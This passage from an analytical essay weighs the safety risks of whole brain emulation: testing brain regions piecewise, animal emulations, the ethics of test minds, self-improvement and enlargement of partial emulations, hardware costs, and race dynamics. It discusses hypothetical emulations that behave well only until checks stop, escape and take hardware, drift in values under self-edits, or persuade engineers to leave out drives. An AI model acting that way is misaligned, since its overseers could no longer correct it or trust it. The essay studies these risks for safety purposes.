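Testing regions separately could easily miss an error that makes a loop between them unstable. Suppose that in the real brain, regions A and B feed into each other. A multiplies any deviation in its input by 1.5 and B multiplies it by 0.63, so each trip around the loop multiplies the deviation by about 0.95, and it dies away. If the emulated B multiplies deviations by 0.70 instead, it is only about 11 percent too strong, which might be good enough to pass its own test. But each trip around the loop now multiplies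 the deviation by 1.05, so it grows.

The illustration assumes that the multiplier never changes. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the growth would stop, possibly in something like a seizure, which the builders would notice immediately. The illustration also assumes that the loop starts with a single error and adds no more, but a faulty region would probably repeat its mistake on every trip. If each trip keeps 95 percent of the old error and adds a new error of 1 percent, the total approaches 1 percent/(1 − 0.95), or 20 percent. The emulation would be stable but still quite wrong, which is much harder to notice.

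Some feedback loops pass through the outside world and take days. An emulation that was slightly colder than the person it copied would get a slightly colder response from her friends. It would learn from that response and might become colder still. No test of a single region would include this loop, because the loop depends on how other people respond.

Joining regions also gives each of them unfamiliar input. An emulated region tested on its own receives signals from a real brain, but once joined it receives signals from other emulated regions, including their errors. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver has a similar problem. The recordings contain few examples of a car drifting off the road, so the program may not correct course when its own small mistakes cause the car to drift.

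Regions also exchange signals that don't pass through synapses. According to the Foresight Institute's report on the 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley said that in the worm *C. elegans* only about one percent of the neuron pairs with correlated activity are connected by a synapse. This doesn't mean that the other 99 percent influence each other directly, because two neurons can be correlated when a third drives both. But the stimulation experiments in worms show that some signals bypass synapses. A project that divided a brain into regions and reconnected only the synapses would lose some of these signals at every border.

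A tested model of part of a brain has already been used in a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the 2024 version of NeuroMechFly, a simulated fruit fly body, used the connectome-based model of fly vision to follow another fly. The vision model had been trained only to detect motion, so this was a useful test of whether it could do something new. But fairly simple artificial controllers replaced the rest of the brain. As the walking fly with a worm's connectome showed, trained components can hide many faults in a brain model.

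A project could avoid some of these problems by testing combinations of regions, but there are too many to test them all. With 200 regions, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Adding one region at a time would be much more practical, since it needs only 199 joins, but it is hard to know how the incomplete brain ought to behave. No healthy animal has only half of its brain regions, and recordings from a whole brain are a poor guide because the missing half would have influenced them. For a fly emulation, researchers could silence the missing regions in a living fly and compare it with the emulation. For a human one, they would have to rely on patients with brain injuries, who rarely lose exactly the tissue the emulation is missing.

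A half-joined human brain is also a partial emulation, so the testing could create the danger it was meant to prevent. If the builders joined the easier regions first, including the cortex, they would at some point run a human learning system without human drives. They could start with the hypothalamus and brainstem instead, but the whole project would have to wait for the hardest parts.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

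Engineers have had similar problems with much simpler machines. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, so a system can be unsafe even if every part is reliable. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified, and the accident came from how they interacted.

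Human values are probably even harder to test in parts. Suppose researchers want to check whether an emulated hypothalamus supports compassion. They can stimulate it and see whether it sends the right chemical signals. But they also need to know whether it sends those signals when a friend is in pain. The input the hypothalamus receives in that situation depends on what the emulated person's cortex has learned over a lifetime. Researchers can therefore run this test only if both regions are present and correctly connected.

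Parts are still worth testing despite Leveson's principle. Aircraft makers rightly run a new engine on the ground before they attach it to a wing. But they also have a specification for the whole aircraft, and they fly it many times before it carries passengers. An emulation's specification is a particular person, and nobody has a recording of a whole human brain to compare the emulation with.

David Dalrymple told the 2023 workshop that a project should check its findings on two substitutes, slices of human brain and organoids (small pieces of tissue grown from human stem cells). These could show whether a neuron model works as well for human cells as for mouse cells, but not how the regions of an adult's brain work together.

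The tests could also miss slow drift. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the longest recordings of brain activity, in every species they cover, are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life. A human emulation could live through two years in a few days if it ran fast enough, so its builders could look for obvious signs of trouble. But they couldn't compare it with the original person after two years, because the scan would have destroyed her brain.

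Even accurate emulations may change as a population in ways that tests of a single copy wouldn't reveal. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou, a researcher at the University of Oxford, discussed how natural selection could act on emulations that copy themselves. For example, if some copies were more eager to make further copies, their share of the population would grow even if no individual's values changed. According to Rao's summary, Avramidou argued that the direction of any drift in the emulations' values depends on their environment, which people could shape to encourage cooperation. A safety test would therefore have to include the society the emulations would live in.

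### What animal emulations can settle

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend modelling the brains of worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies accurately before scaling up to mammals. These brains are small enough for researchers to map the wiring and record or disturb many of the neurons. Animal brains also share a long evolutionary history, so much of what modellers learn from flies and mice should help them model human brains.

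| Animal | What an accurate emulation could help to settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whether a model needs signals that bypass synapses | How large brain regions interact |
| Fly | Whether learning stays accurate for a whole lifetime | How a mammal's cortex learns |
| Mouse | Whether innate drives and a cortex work together properly | Long-term plans and moral ideas |
| Monkey | Whether long social relationships survive copying | Language and moral reasoning |

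Flies would be especially good for testing learning. A male remembers being rejected by a female, so researchers could give an emulated male the same experience and see whether the emulation changed in the same way. They could also test individuality. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as preferring to turn left or right. A laboratory could film a fly for a week, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation had the same preference.

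Flies also live for only a few weeks to about three months, so an emulation could run for a normal lifetime. One group of researchers has recorded neurons in a living fly for 30 seconds every five minutes over seven days, and another has made a small window for repeated imaging over up to 50 days. Both methods work better for small groups of neurons than for whole brains, but they could show whether an emulation's learning was starting to go wrong.

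Researchers could use mouse emulations to find out how much brain chemistry matters for social behaviour. Mouse mothers build nests and carry stray pups back to them, and sensors can now track oxytocin in a living mouse brain. If an emulated mother looked after her virtual pups only when the model included oxytocin, the builders of a human emulation would have a very good reason to include it.

If leaving out some chemical made no difference to an emulated mouse, it could still make a difference to an emulated person. Animal emulations can therefore give much better evidence that a detail is necessary than that a human emulation can do without it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that mice are not "miniature humans" and give the example of their eyesight, which is so poor that it would count as legal blindness in a person.

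The gap is much wider for morality. A mouse can care for its pups and learn its place in a hierarchy, but it can't keep a promise to a stranger or feel guilty about a lie. A monkey emulation would be a closer test of social behaviour, but it still couldn't show whether an emulated person would stay honest. For example, the two Iowa patients with early brain damage might have passed any test that a monkey could take.

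A human emulation could also work out that its builders were checking for good behaviour, and might behave well until the checks stopped. An emulated mouse would not know that experimenters will delete it if it bites. A perfect record with four animal species would be good evidence that the scanning and modelling worked, but much weaker evidence that a human emulation meant what it said.

### How long the animal steps would take

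Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain finely enough to see its synapses in five years would take 40 to 50 91-beam electron microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. More optimistic estimates are as low as about 80 microscope-years. One American project planned to use two of these microscopes to image up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about two percent of the whole, in five years.

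A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. At 200 microscope-years per mouse brain, imaging one human brain would take 600,000 microscope-years, so a project would need much faster methods before the final step. Faster methods are being developed, and light microscopes have already imaged entire mouse brains in expanded tissue in a day per colour channel, though not finely enough to trace every connection.

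Modellers studying memory need maps of several mice that have learned different things, because each mouse's experiences change its wiring. They also have to wait for the mice to grow up and learn, and faster microscopes can't shorten that wait. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and roughly $1 billion.

Participants in the 2024 workshop thought low-fidelity emulations would be quicker. According to Rao, their ballpark estimates were four years for a mouse, five to six for a macaque and seven for a human, with the human emulation costing $1 billion to $2 billion. If all three projects began at once, the builders would have only a year or two to learn from the macaque emulation before the human one was ready. If each project began when the last one finished, they would take 16 or 17 years in total. The participants also listed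 as a serious risk of the low-fidelity approach that tests can't easily cover every relevant task and behaviour.

A project that completed every step would therefore be slow, and rivals could overtake it by skipping some. Its successes might also encourage rivals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse emulation to be the milestone that triggers massive investment in emulating humans, and other people could try to scale up the mouse emulation itself. A mouse emulation built as a safety check might therefore leave less time for the remaining checks.

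### Minds made for testing

Building an emulation in stages would also create many temporary minds. If an accurate emulation can feel pain or fear, an inaccurate one might too, and a careful project would make far more inaccurate emulations than accurate ones. Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop listed the treatment of virtual laboratory animals and failed uploads among its ethical concerns.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed a "principle of assuming the most" for such cases in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014). Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. If an experiment would be too cruel to perform on a real mouse, they shouldn't perform it on an emulated one without the same justification and care.

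The principle doesn't require anyone to settle whether software can be conscious, which is useful because philosophers may never agree. But it is harder to apply to faulty emulations. A faulty mouse emulation might suffer in ways no real mouse does, or be unable to show distress because the fault affects its behaviour. Treating it like a healthy mouse could then protect it too little, or more than necessary if the fault has left it unable to feel.

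*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show how bad the process could be for a human emulation. In 2080, a company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to their average. At first her mind is incoherent. The company adjusts her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of biological processing she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis. Her thinking becomes coherent after about another million years.

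The numbers are fictional, and the story isn't a prediction of what a typical emulation would go through. A copy of one person might start out much more coherent than an average of thousands of people. But the story shows why success with earlier species wouldn't necessarily protect the first human emulation. The company still has to tune a human brain, and it can only find out what works by running faulty versions.

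Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. A human emulation would easily meet that standard. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until people have resolved the ethical problems, though they don't rule out doing it ethically.

A working animal emulation could also do good by sparing a great many real animals. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that simulated mice could replace real ones in some medical experiments. But the modellers would first need real animals to scan and to compare with their emulations.

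Sandberg suggests several ways to reduce suffering in emulations, such as blocking the pain system more precisely than any drug could, or running the emulation too briefly for it to experience anything. Both seem sensible for testing a model of vision, but they would be much less suitable for testing values. Slow drift in values appears only in long runs. A person who can't feel pain or fear may also treat other people differently, and the builders couldn't find out how an emulated person behaves when frightened without frightening it.

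## Could a partial emulation improve itself or be built into a stronger AI?

A partial emulation probably couldn't improve itself much unless it was already close to a complete person. People could more easily enlarge one, train it or combine it with their own software, and they might start with an emulation as limited as a mouse's brain. Discussions of emulation often treat these two dangers as one.

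### What self-improvement requires

To improve itself deliberately, an emulation would have to be able to learn, or it couldn't find out which changes worked. It would need goals that a better mind would help it achieve, and access to its own code. It would also have to run fast enough to make progress before its operators noticed or ran out of money. Operators decide whether it has access, so the table covers whether the emulation could use it.

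| Partial emulation | Can it learn? | Does it have goals? | Could it use access to its code? | Is it cheap to speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Yes, if it has update rules | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen human brain | No | Yes, for as long as it stays coherent | Barely | No |
| Mouse brain | Yes, if it has update rules | Yes, such as food and safety | No | Yes |
| Human cortex without innate drives | Yes, if it has update rules | Only those that training supplies | Perhaps, after much training | No |
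| Nearly complete person | Yes, perhaps with errors | Yes, perhaps distorted | Yes | No |

An emulated mouse can want things and learn how to get them, but it does not know that it is running on a computer. Running it for a thousand years would presumably give it more experience but not abilities beyond those of a mouse.

A frozen human emulation could understand the idea of self-improvement and might suggest a change, but it would forget the result of testing it. Its operators could give it written notes, which is partly how language models handle long tasks, but an emulation that stayed coherent for only a minute would spend most of that minute reading them.

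The cortex is the hardest case to judge. A commenter on *Straightforward steps to marginally improve odds* expects it to be the easiest part of the brain to get working, partly because engineers can more easily test whether a system solves problems than whether it feels angry at the right times. If Byrnes is right about innate drives, a cortex without them wouldn't try to rewrite itself out of ambition. Developers would have to supply the rewards, and if they rewarded success at long, difficult tasks, the cortex might learn that becoming more capable helped. By then, though, the developers would already have made it part of a different system.

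Only a nearly complete emulation of a person comes close to meeting every requirement. The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* explicitly allows a complete emulation to modify itself, and expresses the hope that it would use its increased intelligence to protect humanity. An almost complete emulation might have the same ability but worse judgement. Most people wouldn't know what to change in their own brain's source code, though an emulated neuroscientist would have a better chance.

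### Would an unfinished emulation refuse to be finished?

The online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* starts from the hypothesis that anything close to a whole brain emulation would quickly choose to become something else. A reader asked whether this meant that an emulation under construction would choose to improve itself before it was finished. The person who started the discussion didn't answer directly, but said that something more productive would become available almost as soon as human emulations existed.

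If a project builds a brain in stages and runs the incomplete versions, one of them might have an opinion about the next stage. This couldn't happen if the builders assembled the whole brain before switching it on. Suppose engineers have emulated a woman well enough for her to talk and work, but without the drives behind sympathy. When they propose to add the drives, she may remember what sympathy was like and want it back, or she may think she works better without it. In the second case, she might persuade the engineers to leave the drives out, even if she understood none of her own code.

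Most of the original discussion is about what other people would do to an emulation. It calls anyone who runs emulations for profit "The Boss". The Boss wants more output and focus, and doesn't want regulators or protesters to stop work. The Boss would also prefer workers who aren't persons, because nobody has ethical obligations to them. Engineers could help The Boss by changing the number of neurotransmitter receptors on the simulated cells, which would change what the emulation finds pleasant or painful. They could also create receptor patterns that never occur in a living brain.

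An emulation in charge of itself might make milder changes, such as adjusting an emotion or preventing dementia in old age. The Boss has a much stronger reason to make large changes, which supports the discussion's prediction that heavily altered, neuromorphic systems would replace faithful emulations at work. But that prediction is about what employers would do, rather than about minds that rewrite themselves.

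### How hard is it to improve a brain?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that people will know only a limited set of useful tweaks to emulations, because brains are complex and will still be poorly understood. Salamon likewise compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a programmer can't change one part without affecting others. But she points out that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and engineers could do the same. They could then copy any version that worked onto all their computers at once.

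*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how experimenters could improve an emulation by trial and error. They would run thousands or millions of copies and alter them in ways that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. They would then test the copies, build the next generation from the best ones and delete the rest. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. The method requires little understanding of the brain, but it requires an owner with a great deal of hardware and few scruples, so it suits a company or a government better than a single emulation trying to improve itself.

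A reader of Hanson's book objected that brains are tougher than he assumes, since people can function even after surgeons remove half of the brain. This suggests that many altered copies would survive, which trial and error requires. But a copy is much more likely to survive a change than to benefit from it.

Eth thinks an emulation could eventually improve its own code repeatedly, but much more slowly than de novo AI could, because the brain's messy architecture would make improvements harder. People would therefore have more time to stop a dangerous one. This is less reassuring for a partial emulation that uses many artificial parts to fill gaps. Its engineers designed those parts and already have a training method that improves them, so the artificial parts would probably be the easiest to make stronger. Each improvement to them would also make the system depend less on what came from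 a person.

### When the mind that checks an edit has changed

According to Eth, every modification would carry some risk of changing an emulation's values, though emulations would presumably try not to become agents they didn't want to be. This caution would help at first, but after many edits, the values an emulation used to judge the next one might already have changed.

Suppose an emulation accepts any edit that leaves it with at least 99 percent of its present concern for strangers. It could accept 100 edits, each of which looked harmless at the time, and end up with

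0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

of the concern it started with. If it compared each new version with a saved copy of the original instead, it would reject the second edit of this kind, because the total loss would exceed one percent.

A saved copy is a useful safeguard, as long as it can judge a mind that may have become much cleverer than it is. Shulman suggests checking copies' loyalties with psychological tests and staged situations, and by inspecting their software directly. But the saved original of a partial emulation may already have distorted values, and checking later versions against it would then preserve the distortion.

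Competition could also overcome an emulation's caution. Shulman describes a market in which emulations multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of their hardware. An emulation that turned down a risky but profitable edit might then earn too little to keep running. He warns that competition could force emulations to adopt edits that made them more productive even if the edits also made them more likely to go insane or change their values. Salamon has a similar worry about a world in which engineers can separate job skills from the rest of a person's mind, and says that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

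Hanson is less worried. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, because they would inherit them from the tangled code that evolution produced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, he doubts that anyone can easily separate a mind's values from its other parts. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and detecting and removing the differences could be expensive. Owners could keep replacing the copies with fresh ones from a single original, but they would lose what the copies had learned, since there may be no easy way to merge several specialists into one mind.

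If Hanson is right that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, an employer couldn't simply cut out a worker's conscience and keep the skills. But an edit meant only to improve the worker's memory might also change what they cared about. His expectation that emulations will have a normal range of human desires applies to good copies of people. A partial emulation may start outside that range, before anyone edits it.

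### Enlarging an animal's brain

Researchers would almost certainly emulate animals before people, so the first emulations that anyone could enlarge would be of animals. Brad Templeton argued in *If we are lucky, our pets may keep us as pets* that scientists would work up from simpler species to chimpanzees and bonobos, and that the first superhuman beings might therefore be apes, a conclusion he called disturbing.

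The blog post *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015) considers a scenario in which an emulated bonobo takes one to ten years to reach human-level ability. It gives at least a 20 percent chance that such an emulation would then improve as quickly as a human emulation created later. Bonobos seem to have fairly general minds, and at least one has shown considerable language ability. An emulated bonobo could also connect directly to other software, which might help it learn. But it might be hard to add many useful neurons to an existing mind, so the size of a bonobo's brain might limit its intelligence.

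In this scenario, owners improve their emulated bonobos by copying the cleverest with small variations, teaching them better and buying faster computers. Medical researchers would have little reason to do this, but armies, financial firms or makers of computer games might. The risk is greatest if many years pass between the first bonobo emulation and the first human one, perhaps because laws delay human emulation. *Uploaded Bonobos* considers mice much less risky, since a project that had emulated a mouse would face few technical obstacles to emulating a bonobo soon afterwards.

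One reader of the 2026 essay argued that an emulated mouse would never lead to runaway superintelligence, however long it ran, and thought this was mostly true even of a chimpanzee. The author replied that the essay described a different danger. While the project was working its way up to humans, somebody else could take the mouse emulation, or rebuild it by similar methods, then make its cortex many times larger and train it with machine learning. The author found it hard to believe that nobody could make an enlarged chimpanzee cortex superhuman in this way.

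The reader seems right about the mouse, which lacks almost everything it would need to improve itself. The author's claim about enlargement is plausible but untested, and it depends on what is enlarged. An adult mouse's connections reflect what that mouse has learned, and they don't specify how to wire in a billion extra neurons. If the cortex starts out nearly random and organises itself through experience, developers might do better to build a large, untrained cortex with a mouse's update rules and teach it from the beginning. They would then need the emulated mouse only as a source of those rules.

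Byrnes's test, whether a system can work out something new, leads to the same conclusion. A snapshot of a mouse's cortex would fail this test. An emulation with accurate update rules can at least learn a new maze, and the same rules might do far more in a larger system. But AI systems already make discoveries in some fields, so developers would want a mouse's update rules only if those rules were better than their own in some way, perhaps because they required far fewer examples.

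The reader doubted that copying neurons would reveal any such algorithm. Researchers can already see every signal inside a language model, but this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. That is a good reason for doubt, but the lack of a theory is less of an obstacle to people who are happy to train a component without understanding it, as the author feared they would.

The reader also argued that if a chimpanzee emulation running a thousand times faster than normal somehow became superintelligent, it would probably be much better aligned than a scaled-up language model. Chimpanzees share many social drives with people. They care for their young and form friendships, but they also kill members of neighbouring groups, and nothing in their evolution prepared them to look after another species. The author replied that the comparison hardly matters, because before anyone had a powerful and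 friendly ape, someone could have used parts of the emulation in a powerful system that wasn't friendly. Developers who want a better problem-solver have no obvious reason to keep the ape's affections.

### The hardware a human emulation needs

Computing costs would make it much harder for a human emulation to improve or copy itself. One 2026 estimate is that running one would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, and cost about $40,000 an hour. The emulation would think at most about five times as fast as a person.

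The estimate starts from a model that Zanichelli and colleagues used to work out computing needs. The model has 170 trillion synapses and moves forward in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second. Updating one synapse takes about eight arithmetic operations per step, so the synapses alone need

170 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>

operations a second. An H100 can do about 67 trillion of these a second, so this would take roughly 200,000 chips. But many neurons fire only one to five times a second, and most of the work goes into synapses where nothing is happening. A program could instead update each synapse only when a signal reaches it. With slightly less precise numbers as well, about 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic, even for an emulation that learns.

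Memory is a bigger problem, because the chips must store every synapse whether or not it is busy. An emulation that learns needs about 20 bytes for each one, or 3.5 petabytes in total (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them all takes

3.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> / (80 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 44,000

chips, which the estimate rounds to 40,000. The lower figures assume that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, leaving enough to fill about 20,000 chips in the central case. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $40,000. Nobody has tested such deletions on a detailed brain simulation, so the cheaper emulation may also be a less accurate one.

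The emulation's speed is limited by how quickly the chips can finish each step. A step represents 100 microseconds of brain activity, and every chip must finish it before any chip can begin the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds and leaves 9 for synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds per step, which is too little time for the neurons alone.

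Five times human speed may be optimistic. Simulating the synapses at human speed would mean moving 10 to 15 petabytes of data in and out of memory each second if none were deleted. Twenty thousand H100s can move at most about 60 petabytes a second, and perhaps only 6 to 18 when the data are scattered, as they would be here. Deleting synapses would reduce this traffic, but on these figures it might still keep the emulation fairly close to human speed.

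This is very different from Hanson's scenario, in which a typical emulation thinks a thousand times faster than a person and the cost rises only in proportion to speed. Salamon's plan for using a four-year lead also relies on speeds like that. Hanson assumes hardware built specially for emulation, which might keep memory much closer to the processors and do far better than an H100. Adding more ordinary chips would help only up to a point, because at a hundred times human speed each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

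An emulation's need for hardware would limit its ability to improve itself. If one emulation needs 20,000 chips, testing changes on a thousand copies would take 20 million. The world is forecast to have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so an escaped emulation could hardly take over 20 million chips without anyone noticing. Its work would also be expensive, at $8,000 to $40,000 for the equivalent of an hour of human thinking, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model, so an emulation that wanted to build a stronger AI might do better to give up its hardware to them.

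### Which partial emulations escape these limits

Leaving out parts of a human brain doesn't necessarily make an emulation need much less hardware. A frozen emulation would need roughly half as much memory as one that learns. But an emulation of only the cortex would have less than a fifth of the brain's neurons and probably most of its synapses, so it would need nearly as many chips as an emulation of the whole brain.

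Animal emulations would be far cheaper to run. At 20 bytes each, the 50 million synapses in the fly connectome would take up one gigabyte, which fits in a phone. A mouse has less than a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If it has about as many synapses per neuron, its emulation would need around 16 chips and cost $32 an hour. A laboratory could use ten times as many chips to speed it up and still pay only $320 an hour. It could also run a thousand mice on fewer chips than one person needs, so breeding experiments like Shulman's would be affordable with mice long before they were with people.

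Enlarging the mouse's brain would remove this advantage, because an emulation with a thousand times as many neurons and synapses would need nearly as much computing power as a human one. But developers would have no reason to keep all the biological detail. In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain's useful computation, several hundred times less than the detailed emulation needs even after the savings in arithmetic. Developers could also train an ordinary artificial network to imitate the emulation. This might work well for a few seconds of behaviour, but probably not for the way a person's beliefs change over months. A team that wanted only the cortex's learning rule could run it on simple artificial neurons, which would take much less computing power than emulating a brain.

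## Can a careful project stay ahead of less careful ones?

A careful project probably couldn't stay ahead for long. It would spend years on checks that its rivals could skip, and some of them aren't trying to emulate a whole person, so they have less to build. Much of what the project published would help its rivals, and keeping everything secret for a decade or more would be very hard.

On the 2024 workshop's estimates, a project that emulated a mouse and a macaque before a human would take 16 or 17 years. A rival who went straight to the human could start nine years later and finish at about the same time. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of competition to build powerful AI, similarly assumes that developers who follow safety procedures use more resources and move more slowly than careless ones. In that study, the risk falls only on the careless developers. A misaligned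 emulation could harm everybody, so its builders would have even less reason to slow down.

Some rivals would be other emulation companies, such as Eon Systems, which announced the "uploaded" fly. Other groups make tools that could speed up any emulation project, and a careful project can't hold those tools back. Asimov Press describes protein barcodes from the nonprofit E11 Bio that make each neuron light up in its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google Research program that checks traced neurons at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a cubic millimetre would take about 620 days, but someone with enough computers could run many copies of the program at once.

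The best-funded rivals want the brain's algorithms without the person.

### Flourish and Astera Neuro

Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025. By June 2026 the company had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to build AI that uses much less electricity than language models. It estimates that the human brain processes information with about a thirtieth of the energy a data-centre graphics card needs, and it hopes to cut the card's consumption by more than 90%.

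Flourish is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to learn how the brain works. One subject will be cortical columns, small groups of neurons that repeat across the cortex. The 2026 essay quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as wanting data at several scales to "support the discovery of the core algorithm". The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to offer a model for consumer devices. Unlike a frozen emulation, this model would be able to learn continuously.

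SiliconANGLE covers the company's plans for power, memory and chips, and mentions no plans for safety. If a system needs a tenth of the power, ten times as many copies can run on the same supply, so saving electricity could add to the risk.

In December 2025, the nonprofit Astera Institute announced that Doris Tsao, known for work on how the brain recognises faces, would lead its Astera Neuro programme, with more than $600 million over the next decade (Astera, 2025). According to Astera's *Neuro*, the programme aims to understand how the brain produces conscious experience and eventually to engineer it. The team hypothesises that the brain builds stable symbols for things in the world and combines them into a model of reality. To test this, the team wants to record and stimulate large numbers of single neurons, in animals and ultimately in people. It hopes the same tools will treat diseases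 such as Alzheimer's and depression. In the longer term, it also wants to find out whether a mind can be "carried onto a new substrate".

Astera also has an AI division, and Astera's *Program Update* says the two programmes run "in tight integration". According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the AI division is looking for the brain's algorithmic principles in order to build human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. Its questions include how an agent keeps learning from experience and what can be learned from the neocortex about learning from little data.

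Another version of Astera's *Neuro-AI* mentions obstacles on the path to "safe and successful AGI" but doesn't explain how Astera would make AGI safe. Astera is much clearer about sharing its work. It promises to release its results, data, code and methods as they come, and would be "delighted if others take our ideas and build on them".

Neither organisation has to copy anyone's memories or reproduce a particular person's drives. Astera plans to study how the self acquires motivations, which could help explain human values, but it could build a strong learning system without waiting for the results.

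### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how far competition would push developers to neglect safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

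A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ represents how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and *e* is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4. B can beat that by choosing a safety level just below 0.2. B's AI would then have less than a 20 percent chance of working, but B thinks a win for A is worth nothing, so it takes the gamble. A can prevent this only by lowering its own safety. In general, B gains by overtaking whenever

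*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

where *s* is A's safety and Δ is A's lead. The left side is the most safety B can keep while still winning, and the right side is what B expects if it lets A win. The safest level that A can afford is therefore Δ/*e*, or 0.3. A wins the race, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

If *e* falls to 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If A also had a lead of 0.5, it could be completely safe.

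That example starts from known capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random, under three assumptions about what the teams know. With µ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
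| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing. In that case, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). With more teams, each is less likely to win without cutting safety, so each has less reason to be careful.

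When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners, which is dangerous if one of them wins. More teams usually increase the risk, but in this second case they can reduce it if skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is unlikely to win in a larger field. With private information, µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

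Nobody can measure enmity or capability on such scales, so these percentages aren't forecasts. They are useful for showing that a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead and on how much its rivals would hate to lose.

### How an emulation race would differ

The model treats each team's capability as fixed, but an emulation project's partial results would make its rivals more capable. Suppose A publishes a good model of how cortical neurons learn, and this raises B's capability from 0.6 to 0.75. A's lead halves, and with *e* = 1, the level of safety it can maintain while staying ahead falls from 0.3 to 0.15, even though A's own capability has not changed.

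The teams would also need different amounts of neuroscience to reach their goals. Suppose that emulating a person requires solutions to 100 problems, and that a company interested only in the cortex's learning algorithm needs 40 of them. If the careful project solves ten a year, starting with those 40, and publishes as it goes, the company can begin building after four years without doing any neuroscience of its own, at least six years before the emulation is ready.

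A team that falls behind in emulation could still cause a disaster by giving its half-finished cortex a task and a reward, although in the model only the winner can cause one. Team B doesn't have to be an emulation project, so beating every other emulation project might not be enough to prevent a disaster.

Enmity might be lower among neuroscientists than among AI companies. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) named whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive as one of the two most uncertain factors in its future. They thought moderately cooperative use was the most likely outcome. Investors have since put half a billion dollars into a single brain-inspired AI company, which makes a competitive culture easier to imagine.

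### Which technology should come last?

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger of emulation probably depends on the order in which the research happens. How suddenly the world changes depends partly on whether computing power, scanning or neuroscience is ready last.

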